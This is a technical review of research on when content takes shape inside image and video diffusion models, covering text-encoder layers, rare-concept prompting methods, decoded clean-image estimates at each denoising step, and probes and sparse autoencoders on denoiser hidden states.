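For the uncommon animals, the judges also said whether the picture showed any animal and whether it showed the right broad class, such as a mammal or a bird. With a mammal like the dik-dik, the pictures from T5's layers tend to show some kind of animal first, then a mammal, and the right species only near the top layer.

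Part of this order follows from the questions themselves. A picture of a dik-dik is also a picture of a mammal and an animal, so the species can never become readable before the class. The experiment shows how large the gap between the stages is.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP, the first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. This contrast with DeepFloyd rests on example pictures, though. When Toker and colleagues plotted the answers to the three questions against depth, the curves for Stable Diffusion followed a similar pattern to those for DeepFloyd.

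### Celebrities

Another experiment used the names of 30 celebrities, in prompts like "a photo of Steve Jobs". The judges said whether each picture showed a person, whether the gender matched, whether the hair and clothing matched the celebrity's style, and whether the face was recognisable. Broad features appeared first, and faces became recognisable only in the last layers.

Toker and colleagues present this as gradual refinement and did not compare more famous people with less famous ones. Celebrities' names are presumably common in captions, yet their faces appear as late as uncommon animals do. A concept can therefore appear late because recognising it takes fine detail, even if it is common in the training data.

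### Other explanations for the delay

The same could be true of the animals. Any kind of owl counts as an "owl", but only one small species of fish counts as a "celestial pearl danio". The two lists don't differ consistently in this way, since "beagle" is also specific and "herring" is broad. But the published curves pool all the animals in each list, so they don't show whether beagles appeared later than owls. Asking about the common animals at several levels of detail too (an animal, a dog, a beagle) would let us compare questions of similar difficulty.

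Spelling may also play a part. Text encoders tend to split unfamiliar names into several tokens, as T5 does even with "pelican", and the encoder has to combine these tokens before it can treat them as one animal. That could take extra layers regardless of how often the animal appeared in training. Toker and colleagues did not report matching the lists by token count. A fair test would include common animals with multi-token names and uncommon ones with single-token names.

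The LAION check makes it unlikely that page views are unrelated to training frequency, but it compares the two lists only as wholes. The counts come from *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023), which split every caption into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. A three-word name like "celestial pearl danio" therefore has no count of its own, and the count for "pike" includes the weapon as well as the fish.

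Counting names also misses what a model can learn from related concepts. A generator trained on few images of dik-diks may have learned much of their appearance from other antelopes. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on corrupting the training data of image generators, measured each concept's frequency in LAION-Aesthetic first by word and then by meaning, which included the captions of related concepts. The second count was higher, but more than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the samples.

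DeepFloyd's developers kept its text encoder, the text-only T5, frozen while they trained the image generator. Counts from image captions are therefore a better guide to how often a concept appeared in the denoiser's training data than to how often it appeared in the encoder's.

The denoiser, rather than the encoder, may still be causing the delay. It can draw the uncommon animals from some inputs, since the main results cover only animals that came out correctly from the last layer. But it may need a more precise input for a dik-dik than for a kangaroo. If so, vectors from layer 12, which differ slightly from the denoiser's usual input, would give a good kangaroo but only a vague antelope, even if the encoder had represented both animals equally well.

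Samuel and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They found that generators can draw rare concepts correctly if one uses a few reference images to select the starting noise carefully. Success with a rare concept thus depends partly on which starting noise the denoiser happens to get, and Toker and colleagues used only four seeds per prompt.

Several experiments could separate the encoder's contribution from the denoiser's:

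- Add the same amount of disturbance to the last layer's vectors for common and uncommon animals. If the uncommon animals are lost first, at least part of the delay comes from the denoiser.
- Decode the same encoder with two different denoisers. A delay that belongs to the encoder should stay at the same layers.
- Train a probe to tell species apart from the encoder's hidden states, which takes the denoiser out of the measurement altogether.

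None of these changes rarity itself. That would require training a system on invented animals with equally long names and equally distinctive looks, and varying only how often each appears. Varying the counts separately for the text encoder and the denoiser would show which count matters.

### Gradual retrieval and facts stored in particular layers

Toker and colleagues see the slow appearance of uncommon animals as evidence that language models spread at least some knowledge across layers and retrieve it gradually. They contrast this with work by Geva, Meng, Arad and their respective colleagues, which treats parts of the network as a memory that stores each fact in particular layers.

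The two views are easier to reconcile than this suggests. If a single layer added nearly all of the model's knowledge about dik-diks, and the layers above it only converted that knowledge into a format the denoiser can use, the pictures would still improve gradually. Averaging across animals also makes sudden changes look gradual. If one animal appears all at once at layer 10 and another at layer 18, their combined curve rises in steps, and with enough animals the steps look like a slope.

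The stages visible within a single animal are better evidence for gradual retrieval, since averaging can't produce them. A more direct test would block the update from one layer at a time and check whether the final picture loses the species. The knowledge is local if one or two layers account for most of the loss, but if many layers each account for a little, Toker and colleagues are right that retrieval is gradual.

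### Rare things and rare combinations

A concept can be rare because the thing itself is rare, like a dik-dik, or because it combines common things in an unusual way, like a horned, bearded raccoon. In the first case, the model has to know what the name refers to. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case compositional rarity. The model can draw each part, but the parts almost never occur together in the training data, so the object's usual appearance suppresses the unusual attribute. *DCR* (2026) gives the examples of a snowy beach and a rainbow at night, where generation often collapses towards a more common scene.

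The animal experiment is weak evidence about rare combinations, because looking up an unfamiliar name is a different task from attaching horns to a raccoon. Some of the Diffusion Lens results for coloured objects may involve such combinations. "A yellow dolphin" formed later than "a cow", but the dolphin prompt is longer as well as stranger. Comparing "a yellow banana" with "a blue banana", which are the same length, would show how much of the delay comes from strangeness alone.

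In *Rare-to-Frequent*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects the final picture. They combined "flower-patterned" with animals drawn at random from ImageNet, a standard set of image categories, and found that Stable Diffusion 3 did worse as the animal's name became rarer in LAION. Results improved markedly when they used "a flower-patterned bear" as the prompt for a few early denoising steps and then returned to the original animal. These findings link rarity to failure but don't show when the pattern or the animal appears during denoising.

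### Starting from a frequent prompt

Park and colleagues turned this observation into a method called R2F. For "a hairy frog", it works as follows:

1. A large language model identifies the rare combination and replaces the object with one that suits the attribute better, giving "a hairy animal".
2. It also rates how much visual detail the attribute needs, from 1 to 5. The rating determines how long the frequent prompt stays in use, from the first 10% of the denoising steps to the first 80%.
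3. During that period, the denoiser receives the frequent and the rare prompt on alternate steps.
4. For the remaining steps, it receives only the original prompt.

The theoretical argument for R2F concerns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image has to change to become more probable given the prompt. Park and colleagues mix the scores for the rare prompt $c_R$ and the frequent prompt $c_F$:

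$$\alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid c_R) + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid c_F)$$

In a two-dimensional Gaussian model, they prove that some mixture comes closer to the true distribution than the rare score alone, provided the model is uncertain enough about the rare attribute. The theorem contains no denoising steps, so it supports mixing the prompts but doesn't explain why the mixing should happen early.

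To test R2F, Park and colleagues built RareBench, which has 320 prompts in eight categories, such as unusual textures, shapes and actions. The language model GPT-4o scored how well each picture matched its prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3, R2F raised the average score from 61.5 to 75.7. The largest gain was for unusual properties like hairiness, from 49.4 to 89.4. Human judges also scored R2F higher in that category, but the gain was smaller, from 66.9 to 86.3.

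Later attempts to reproduce the result found smaller gains. Park and colleagues had used a single random seed. *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost* (Ruan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used five and found that R2F raised the average over the eight categories from 52.2 to 61.3 with Stable Diffusion 3, but lowered it from 52.9 to 50.6 with FLUX.1-dev. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used its own language-model scoring and found an average gain of only about 1.5 points with Stable Diffusion 3. R2F evidently helps in some systems, but its benefit depends on the generator, the seeds and the scoring method.

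Three newer methods report higher scores than R2F, though only one of them, ADAPT, also moves from a frequent prompt to a rare one.

| Method | What it changes | Generator | RareBench average without and with the method | R2F's average in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | When to switch prompts, plus two forms of extra guidance | Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 to 83.1 | 75.7 |
| RADIANCE | The balance between object and attribute, step by step | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 to 84.7 | 81.7 |
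| CI-Diff | The strength of the unusual attribute | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 to 88.4 | 75.1, on Stable Diffusion 3 |

The CI-Diff averages cover the eight original RareBench categories and come from a different scoring procedure, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

*ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the denoiser's attention to determine when to switch from the frequent concept to the rare one. It records the strongest attention that each token in the rare prompt receives anywhere in the image, and switches once the highest of these values fall below a threshold. The tokens that distinguish the two prompts, such as "frog" in "a hairy frog", took the longest to settle.

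The better timing from ADAPT's adaptive schedule accounts for only a small part of the method's gain. Changing the pooled prompt vector raised the average from 75.7 to 79.8, and adding the schedule raised it to 80.7. The full method, which also strengthens the attribute inside the network, reached 83.1.

RADIANCE keeps the rare prompt throughout. At every step, it decodes the clean-image estimate and uses CLIP to compare it with two reference pictures, one of the object and one of the attribute. If the estimate matches one of them less well, the method strengthens that one's influence on the next step and weakens the other's. It prioritizes the attribute in the early steps and the object later.

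CI-Diff, the method of Jiang, Wang and colleagues, compares the denoiser's noise estimate for the rare prompt ("a hairy octopus") with its estimate for the plain object ("an octopus"), and adds the difference to the usual guided estimate:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{rare}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{common}})\big]$$

The factor $s$ sets how strongly the method emphasises "hairy". High values of $s$ distort the animal, so CI-Diff also supplies the outline of an ordinary octopus from 10% to 90% of the way through denoising.

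### Does rarity delay content in time?

R2F shows that changing the prompt during part of denoising can fix some pictures, so the generator must be able to draw combinations that it usually gets wrong. This doesn't establish when the rare attribute normally appears. It might form late and need a head start, appear early and then vanish, or never appear at all, and a frequent prompt could help in any of these cases.

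Other results also count against a special role for timing. CI-Diff applies its extra term without switching between prompts. In Park and colleagues' experiments, rewording the prompt, which also involves no schedule, raised the score for unusual actions from 71.9 to 85.6, compared with 80.0 for R2F. However, rewording lowered the score for unusual shapes.

Park and colleagues also tried stopping the frequent prompt at fixed points between step 5 and step 40 of 50. Unusual properties and textures did better when it stayed in use longer, and unusual shapes did better when it stopped early. This fits the idea that coarse features settle before fine ones. But every prompt in the test was rare, so the results show differences between kinds of attribute, not the effect of rarity.

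Ruan and colleagues measured something closer to timing. Their method, RAP, switches prompts when the relative difference between the two scores falls below a threshold:

$$\delta_t = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_F) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_R) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_F) \rVert}$$

The difference tended to shrink as denoising went on, so the choice between the frequent and the rare prompt seems to matter most in the early steps. The same might be true of two common prompts, such as "a dog" and "a cat", so without that comparison we can't attribute the pattern to rarity. The switching point also varied between seeds. On Stable Diffusion 3, RAP's average was less than half a point above that of R2F's preset schedule.

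The most direct comparison of rare and common prompts over time is an illustration in the CI-Diff paper. For "a brownish octopus", attention to the unusual word stays on the animal throughout denoising. For a rare prompt, it spreads out and weakens sharply in the middle and late steps, and the attribute does not appear in the final picture. If this is typical, rare attributes may fade during denoising instead of arriving late, and recording only the first step at which an attribute is readable would miss the problem. But the evidence is a few attention maps, which show where the network draws information from, not what a reader could recover.

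No one seems to have directly measured how a concept's rarity affects the denoising step at which it first becomes readable. Researchers could do this with existing tools by decoding the clean-image estimate at every step for matched prompts, such as "a hairy dog" and "a hairy frog", and having the same judge look for hair. The pictures that end up with hair would show whether rare attributes appear later, and adding those that don't would show whether rare attributes fade.

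None of these studies covers autoregressive generators, so they don't show whether rarity changes the position at which content appears in those models. A next-scale model would allow a cleaner test than a raster model, because researchers could compare the scale at which hair first appears on the dog and on the frog, regardless of where each animal is in the image.

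## Decoding the predicted image at each denoising step

A picture from every denoising step would show when, for example, hair appears on a frog or red on a dog. Researchers get these pictures by decoding the estimate of the clean image at each step, because the latent that passes from step to step decodes to little more than coloured noise for much of the run. They can calculate the estimate from numbers the sampler already has, so the method needs no training or extra pass through the denoiser and takes little compute. However, the early pictures are blurred, and the blur is easy to misinterpret.

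### From the noisy latent to the clean-image estimate

Many current generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use flow matching. In this approach, a noisy latent is a weighted mix of the finished latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, which falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished latent) during generation. The image decoder was trained on clean latents, so when it decodes a noisy one, it turns the noise into pixels along with any picture present. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found directly decoded latents uninformative for this reason in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. *SemanticNVS* (Chen, Wewer and colleagues, 2026), a system that draws a scene from new camera positions, also extracts image features from the estimate rather than the noisy latent, which has few cues about content.

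A flow-matching denoiser predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$, which is the difference between the noise and the finished latent. Subtracting $t$ times the velocity from the noisy latent cancels the noise:

$$z_t - t\,v = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon - t\,\epsilon + t\,z_0 = z_0$$

During generation, the true velocity is unknown, so one uses the network's prediction $\hat v$ and gets the estimate $\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v$. Take a single number in the latent, with $z_0 = 2$, $\epsilon = -1$ and $t = 0.75$:

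- The noisy value is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.25$.
- The velocity is $-1 - 2 = -3$.
- The estimate is $-0.25 - 0.75 \times (-3) = 2$, the correct value.

Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict the noise. Their latent is $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and solving for $z_0$ gives

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

Many papers write $\alpha_t$ as $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. At the noisiest steps, $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies errors in the predicted noise. If $\alpha_t = 0.1$, an error of 0.05 moves the estimate by about 0.5.

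The formula has to match the model's conventions. *ATHENA* (2026), a method for generating the correct number of objects, uses $z_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon$ with no division. Chen and colleagues do the same because their noisy latent is $z_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$. Some code defines the velocity with the opposite sign, which would turn the 2 in the example into −2.5. A quick check is to add known noise to the latent of a real image, put the true noise or velocity into the formula, and confirm that it recovers the original latent.

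To record a whole run, one calculates the estimate at every step, reverses any scaling the model applies to its latents, and decodes the result. The sampler continues from its noisy latent, so saving the pictures doesn't change the final image.

### Why early estimates are blurred

In the numerical example, the estimate was exact because the velocity was exact. A real denoiser receives only the noisy latent and the prompt, and many finished pictures could fit both. Training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability. *Which Tokens to Merge?* (2026) gives the formal version, Tweedie's formula, in which the estimate is the mean of the clean images given the noisy one.

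Suppose a door is equally likely to be red or blue. In RGB values, red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is purple. Predicting purple gives a squared error of 0.5 whichever colour is right. Predicting red gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict a purple door even if it has never seen one. In a latent model, the averaging happens before decoding, so the door may not come out exactly purple.

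Uncertainty about position or number has a similar effect. If a dog could stand slightly further left or right, its outline is smeared in the average, and if there could be three or four apples, the fourth is faint. Chen and colleagues observed that estimates become blurrier as noise increases, and imitated this in training by blurring clean images more at higher noise levels. A uniform blur only roughly imitates a real estimate, which can be sharp where all the possible pictures agree.

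A detail missing from the decoded picture may already be determined. Many samplers add no new noise after the start, so the starting noise fully determines the final picture. Such a run may be certain to end with a red door while the estimate still shows a purple one, because the network averages over every picture that fits the latent instead of predicting the outcome of this run. Yamamoto and colleagues found that the hidden states can also contain more than the estimate shows. Some probes detect the main object before it is visible.

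To measure how much the blur hides, one can take a finished picture with a red door, add noise up to level $t$, run the denoiser once and decode the estimate. If judges can't tell from the decoded image that the door is red, then a purple door at the same noise level in an ordinary run is no evidence that the colour is undecided.

Guidance can mislead in the opposite direction. Many generators run the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. If the estimated redness of a door is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a guidance strength of 5 gives $0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. The decoded door then looks fully red, although the network's average with the prompt is only 0.6. Anyone publishing such pictures should state which prediction they decoded.

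### How quickly still images take shape

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) shows decoded estimates from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In all three, the layout and main objects are visible very early. The paper's method saves computation by scoring these estimates and dropping the lower-scoring candidates before they are finished. In one 64-step configuration, it starts with eight candidate images and keeps four at step 16 and two at step 32. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to detect unsafe content and steer generation away from it, but warns that fine details may be unreliable at high noise.

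In their paper on *CAST*, a method for fine-tuning image generators, Yu and Lu (2026) decoded the predicted image at every step in three recent models and used CLIP to score how well it matched the prompt. The score rose steeply during the first 10% to 20% of denoising and then levelled off. The curve bent most sharply 11% of the way through for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By that point, the decoded pictures showed the main layout.

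These figures are useful for general content but not for individual properties. A picture of a white dog and a red cat may match the prompt "a red dog and a white cat" almost as well as the correct picture, so the score could level off before the colours are on the right animals. The percentages are also hard to compare between models, since samplers space their noise levels differently. With a schedule that takes small steps at first, the latent may still be more than 90% noise after a fifth of the steps. It's best to publish the noise level along with the step number.

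Comparing each estimate with the final picture instead of with the prompt would show more directly how close the run is to its end. Taioli, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *DiTailed*, did this for an image-editing model that turns photographs of furniture and other products into studio shots. Across 400 examples, the average similarity between CLIP's representations of the two pictures was already 0.723 at $t = 1$, when the latent is pure noise, and rose towards 1 as denoising went on.

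The rise to 1 is guaranteed because the last estimate is the final picture. The high starting value of 0.723 is less surprising given that the model receives a photograph of the product and an instruction to put it on a white background, so much of the result is known before denoising begins. We can't tell how much of the 0.723 comes from white backgrounds and common furniture shapes without a baseline, such as the similarity between each first estimate and the final picture of a different product.

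Taioli and colleagues also decoded the final-layer hidden states at the positions of the input photograph, which the model normally discards. After they trained these states to match the target picture, the similarity at $t = 1$ was 0.823, higher than for the clean-image estimate. The estimate may therefore not be the best available prediction of the final picture, though the extra training or a sharper image could explain the difference.

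None of these measurements shows the first denoising step at which a colour, a count or a relation becomes readable. The closest work so far tracks video generators' answers to visual puzzles from one step to the next.

### Several candidate answers in one picture

Wang and colleagues gave video generators an opening image and a task, such as moving an object through a maze, and decoded the clean-image estimate throughout denoising. Most of the published examples come from VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video model Wan2.2 trained further on visual reasoning tasks. These models denoise all frames together, so even the first step yields an estimate of the entire video.

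Early estimates often contained several answers at once. In one maze, a robot took both the upper and the lower route, and the upper one faded over later steps. In a game of noughts and crosses, the early estimate highlighted several possible winning moves. When an L-shaped object had to rotate, the early picture showed several orientations on top of each other. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found such patterns in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks in which the model went straight to one answer.

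They interpret this as the model reasoning by exploring several solutions in parallel and discarding the poor ones. But an average over possible videos would look the same. If the network gives each of two routes a probability of one half, the best estimate under squared error shows both at half strength, just as the door is purple.

Wang and colleagues argue that the patterns are not ordinary blur, because blur and ghosting usually lack a clear meaning, while these candidates are coherent and fit the task. They also counted the distinct candidates visible at each step and found considerably more in VBVR-Wan2.2 than in general video models.

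Neither point rules out averaging. An average of two sensible routes would show both routes, so it should look coherent. The additional training would also make the model's possible videos more relevant to the task, so the average would include more recognisable candidates. The pictures are good evidence that the model assigns probability to several answers early on, but they don't show that it compares those answers and rejects the worse ones. Small differences in the noise could also lead the run to one of them.

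Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of noise. Replacing the latent of the whole video with fresh noise at a single step reduced VBVR-Wan2.2's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame at every step did much less damage, which they take as evidence that reasoning proceeds across steps and not across frames. But the comparison is uneven, because the first test destroys every frame and the second leaves all but one intact. Any diffusion model would do worse if it lost its latent midway. Their measurement of when noise disrupts the run most is more informative. Disruption peaked around steps 20 to 30 of 50, so the latent at those steps seems to contain decisions that the remaining steps can't easily rebuild.

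Models compressed to run in very few steps are harder to study this way. In a four-step version of the system, the noise level sometimes fell so far in the first step that the candidates were no longer visible, and the score dropped to 0.605.

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) again describe several paths in models trained on a larger set of tasks. Several of these researchers also worked on the first paper, so this isn't an independent replication.

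### Wrong answers rarely become right

If the models were evaluating candidate answers, one might expect them to replace wrong answers with right ones during denoising. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in *VGI-Bench*, a benchmark of 27 visual reasoning tasks for video generators. They ran four open models (Wan2.2, VBVR-Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX2.3) with 40 denoising steps each and decoded intermediate states for 117 task instances. For each instance, they labelled whether the visible answer had changed between six pairs of steps, giving 702 labelled pairs.

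| Steps compared | Unreadable | Unchanged | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

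"Unreadable" means that at least one of the two videos was too unclear to show an answer. Each row covers 117 instances, so 0.9% is one case. Across the whole study, two wrong answers became right, five right answers became wrong, and 95 wrong answers changed to different wrong ones.

He and colleagues conclude that the answer is largely settled within the first few steps. The table supports the slightly different claim that success or failure is nearly always fixed by step 4, after which an answer switched between right and wrong in only one of 351 pairs. The particular wrong answer is less stable and changed in about a quarter of cases between steps 10 and 20.

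The first row also spans only one step while the last spans 20, so the change per step falls much faster than the percentages do. Readable answers are unstable at the very start, where 15 of the 36 pairs that were readable at steps 1 and 2 changed.

Corrections are rare partly because the tasks are hard. Wan2.2 scored 21.6 out of 100 on the benchmark and HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 19.1. As He and colleagues point out, a model that solves few tasks will mostly move between wrong answers. A maze also has many more wrong routes than right ones. Still, random guessing among five options would correct a wrong answer in a quarter of changes, whereas here it happened in 2 of 97.

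### Do the two findings conflict?

The main findings are compatible because they concern different changes. Wang and colleagues describe several faint answers becoming one clear one. He and colleagues count how often one clear answer replaces another, and their labels have no category for a picture with several candidates. A maze with two faint routes at step 2 may well have counted as unreadable. If it then settled on the correct route, the table would show an unreadable pair followed by unchanged pairs, and no correction.

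The findings on self-correction are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues also claim that models sometimes choose a wrong answer and revise it a few steps later. In one of their examples, the first step shows the wrong number of cubes in the wrong arrangement, and later steps fix both. They don't report how often this happens. A handful of examples is consistent with the two corrections in He and colleagues' 702 pairs, but with so few corrections, it is hard to regard correction as a regular part of how these models work.

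The difference in tasks could still matter. VBVR-Wan2.2 appears in both studies, but Wang and colleagues tested it largely on a benchmark built alongside its training data, which consists of abstract synthetic scenes. VGI-Bench uses realistic images, and its published rates combine all four models. Corrections may be more common when a capable model works on familiar tasks.

The decoding may also differ, since He and colleagues' protocol does not specify whether they decoded the noisy latents or the clean-image estimates. The clean-image estimates seem more likely, because 78% of pairs were readable by steps 3 and 4, when the latents should still be mostly noise.

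Running VBVR-Wan2.2 on both sets of tasks, with the same decoding and an added label for pictures with several candidates, would settle most of this. The key measurement would be how often the correct candidate survives, compared with how strongly it appeared at the start. If correct candidates survive more often than their initial strength predicts, the later steps contribute more than a random choice. People should do the labelling, or at least check it, since Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models get exact numbers wrong and overlook fine visual evidence when they judge such tasks.

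## Reading the hidden layers of the denoising network

The clean-image estimate shows only what the denoiser outputs. Researchers can look in the hidden states of the denoiser's blocks for information that hasn't reached the output yet. They have recovered the rough positions of objects from these states during the first denoising step, when the estimate shows nothing recognisable. Each reading is specific to one step and one block.

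Much of this work used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whose denoiser is a U-Net. At each step, its blocks shrink the array from 64 × 64 positions to 8 × 8 (the downward path, ending in the bottleneck) and then enlarge it again (the upward path). Skip connections copy states from the downward path to the upward path, bypassing the bottleneck.

### Probes for objects and depth

Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from flat images without depth labels, yet its pictures usually have a consistent perspective. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether its hidden states represent depth. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing offensive or distorted images and those without depth or a clear main object. They labelled the finished images with two existing vision models, TRACER, which marked the main object, and MiDaS, which estimated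 the relative distance of every pixel. They trained their probes on 246 images and tested them on the other 371.

The probe for the main object is

$$\hat d = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Interp}(W h_{\ell,t})\big),$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ holds the states from self-attention layer $\ell$ at step $t$. The matrix $W$ turns the state at each position into one score for "object" and one for "background", and $\mathrm{Interp}$ enlarges the resulting map to 512 × 512 pixels. The depth probe has a single score per position and no softmax. Chen and colleagues trained a new probe for each of 16 layers at each of 15 steps, or 240 probes per property.

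Such a probe can add very little of its own. At a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, the object probe has only 2,560 weights, and it classifies each position from that position's state alone. It can't compare neighbouring positions to find an outline, so each state must already contain the distinction between object and background.

Two controls show how much the trained denoiser contributes. A denoiser with random weights tests whether the probe could fit the labels from any large set of numbers. The image decoder, which receives only the latent, tests whether the noisy latent already contains the information in an easily readable form.

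| Source of the hidden states | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser (average) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights (best) | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

The Dice coefficient measures object overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. For depth, a lower score is better. The probes improved steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. In the published examples, a probe outlined the main object at step 2 and recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5. MiDaS failed on the decoded images of the same room until step 11.

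The gap between steps 5 and 11 probably overstates the advantage of hidden states, because Chen and colleagues gave MiDaS pictures decoded from the noisy latents rather than from the clean-image estimates, which would have been much easier to interpret. The hotel room is also only one example. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its step numbers belong to a 15-step run of a U-Net that newer designs have largely replaced. Its lasting result is that a simple probe can recover the scene's geometry while the decoded latent still looks like noise.

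The results also depended on which layer was probed. In the early steps, layers on the upward path gave better readings than those on the downward path. Convolutional layers were generally weaker than self-attention layers and improved only where the array had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that a small filter could cover much of the image. Claims that something is readable at step 2 therefore apply to well-chosen layers.

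To test whether the denoiser uses this information, the researchers shifted the mask of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then used gradient descent to adjust the hidden states in the upward path's self-attention layers during the first five steps, until the probe's prediction matched the shifted mask. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same. The object in the new picture overlapped with the shifted mask at a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar change to the depth map, in all self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

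Changing the states that the probe reads therefore changes the object's position. But gradient descent can push those states to values that never occur in a normal run, so the experiment is better evidence that the states can control the picture than that they normally do.

*Diffusion Probe* and *Toward Early Quality Assessment*, both from CVPR 2026, also use probes early in generation to predict the overall quality of the finished image. An operator could use such a score to drop poor candidates early, but the score doesn't show what is wrong with them. Some prompts produce worse pictures than others regardless of the starting noise, so a probe could appear accurate just by recognising difficult prompts. Such a probe wouldn't help an operator choose between images of the same prompt, so a fair test should check whether the probe can rank them.

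### Predicting the layout during the first step

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features from the hidden states, and the researcher names them afterwards, whereas a probe finds only the property its designer chose in advance. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi applied sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025).

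They ran 200,000 prompts for 50 steps each and recorded what three blocks added to the hidden state at every position. The blocks were the bottleneck and its nearest neighbours with text attention on the downward and upward paths. For each recorded vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b.$$

The vector $x$ has 1,280 numbers and $a$ has 5,120 features, of which TopK keeps the 10 or 20 strongest. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, plus a small term to revive features that have stopped activating. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state.

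The researchers trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of denoising, and for each block. Feature numbers therefore don't correspond from one step to another, so the researchers matched features by the similarity of their names. Training one autoencoder took between 20 minutes and an hour on a single GPU.

With 20 active features, the autoencoder for the bottleneck reproduced only 63% of the variance in the prompted states at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps. Even if no feature for "dog" is active, information about a dog may still be in the part that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

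To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used a set of vision models to mark and label every object in them. They then compared each feature's active area with each object's area using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A feature received an object's name if the IoU was above 0.5. A feature from the first step is therefore named after what later appears where it was active.

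Predicting the layout of a new picture takes four steps:

1. Run the denoiser once on the starting noise and record the states of one block.
2. At each position, find the most active features and use the word vectors of their names to give the position a vector of its own.
3. Compare this vector with the word vector of a noun from the prompt, such as "church".
4. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold.

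All of this happens during the first denoising step, before the latent is updated. On 5,000 test prompts, masks predicted from the bottleneck at this point had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Two masks of equal size with that IoU overlap on about 41% of each mask's area. The block on the upward path, which has 256 positions compared with the bottleneck's 64, generally gave better masks.

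Accuracy rose until the middle of denoising and then levelled off. Part of the plateau comes from errors in the labels, which were often less accurate than the masks predicted at the last step. In one example, the mask for "church" covers the whole building at the middle step but leaves out the doors and windows at the end, presumably because those areas have more specific features by then.

Some of the 0.26 may reflect where objects usually are. Grass is usually at the bottom of a picture and sky at the top, so a method could do moderately well without information about the particular image. Tinaz and colleagues also found features that activate only in certain corners or along certain edges, regardless of content. Comparing each predicted mask with a second image, made from the same prompt with different noise, would show how much of the accuracy is specific to the run.

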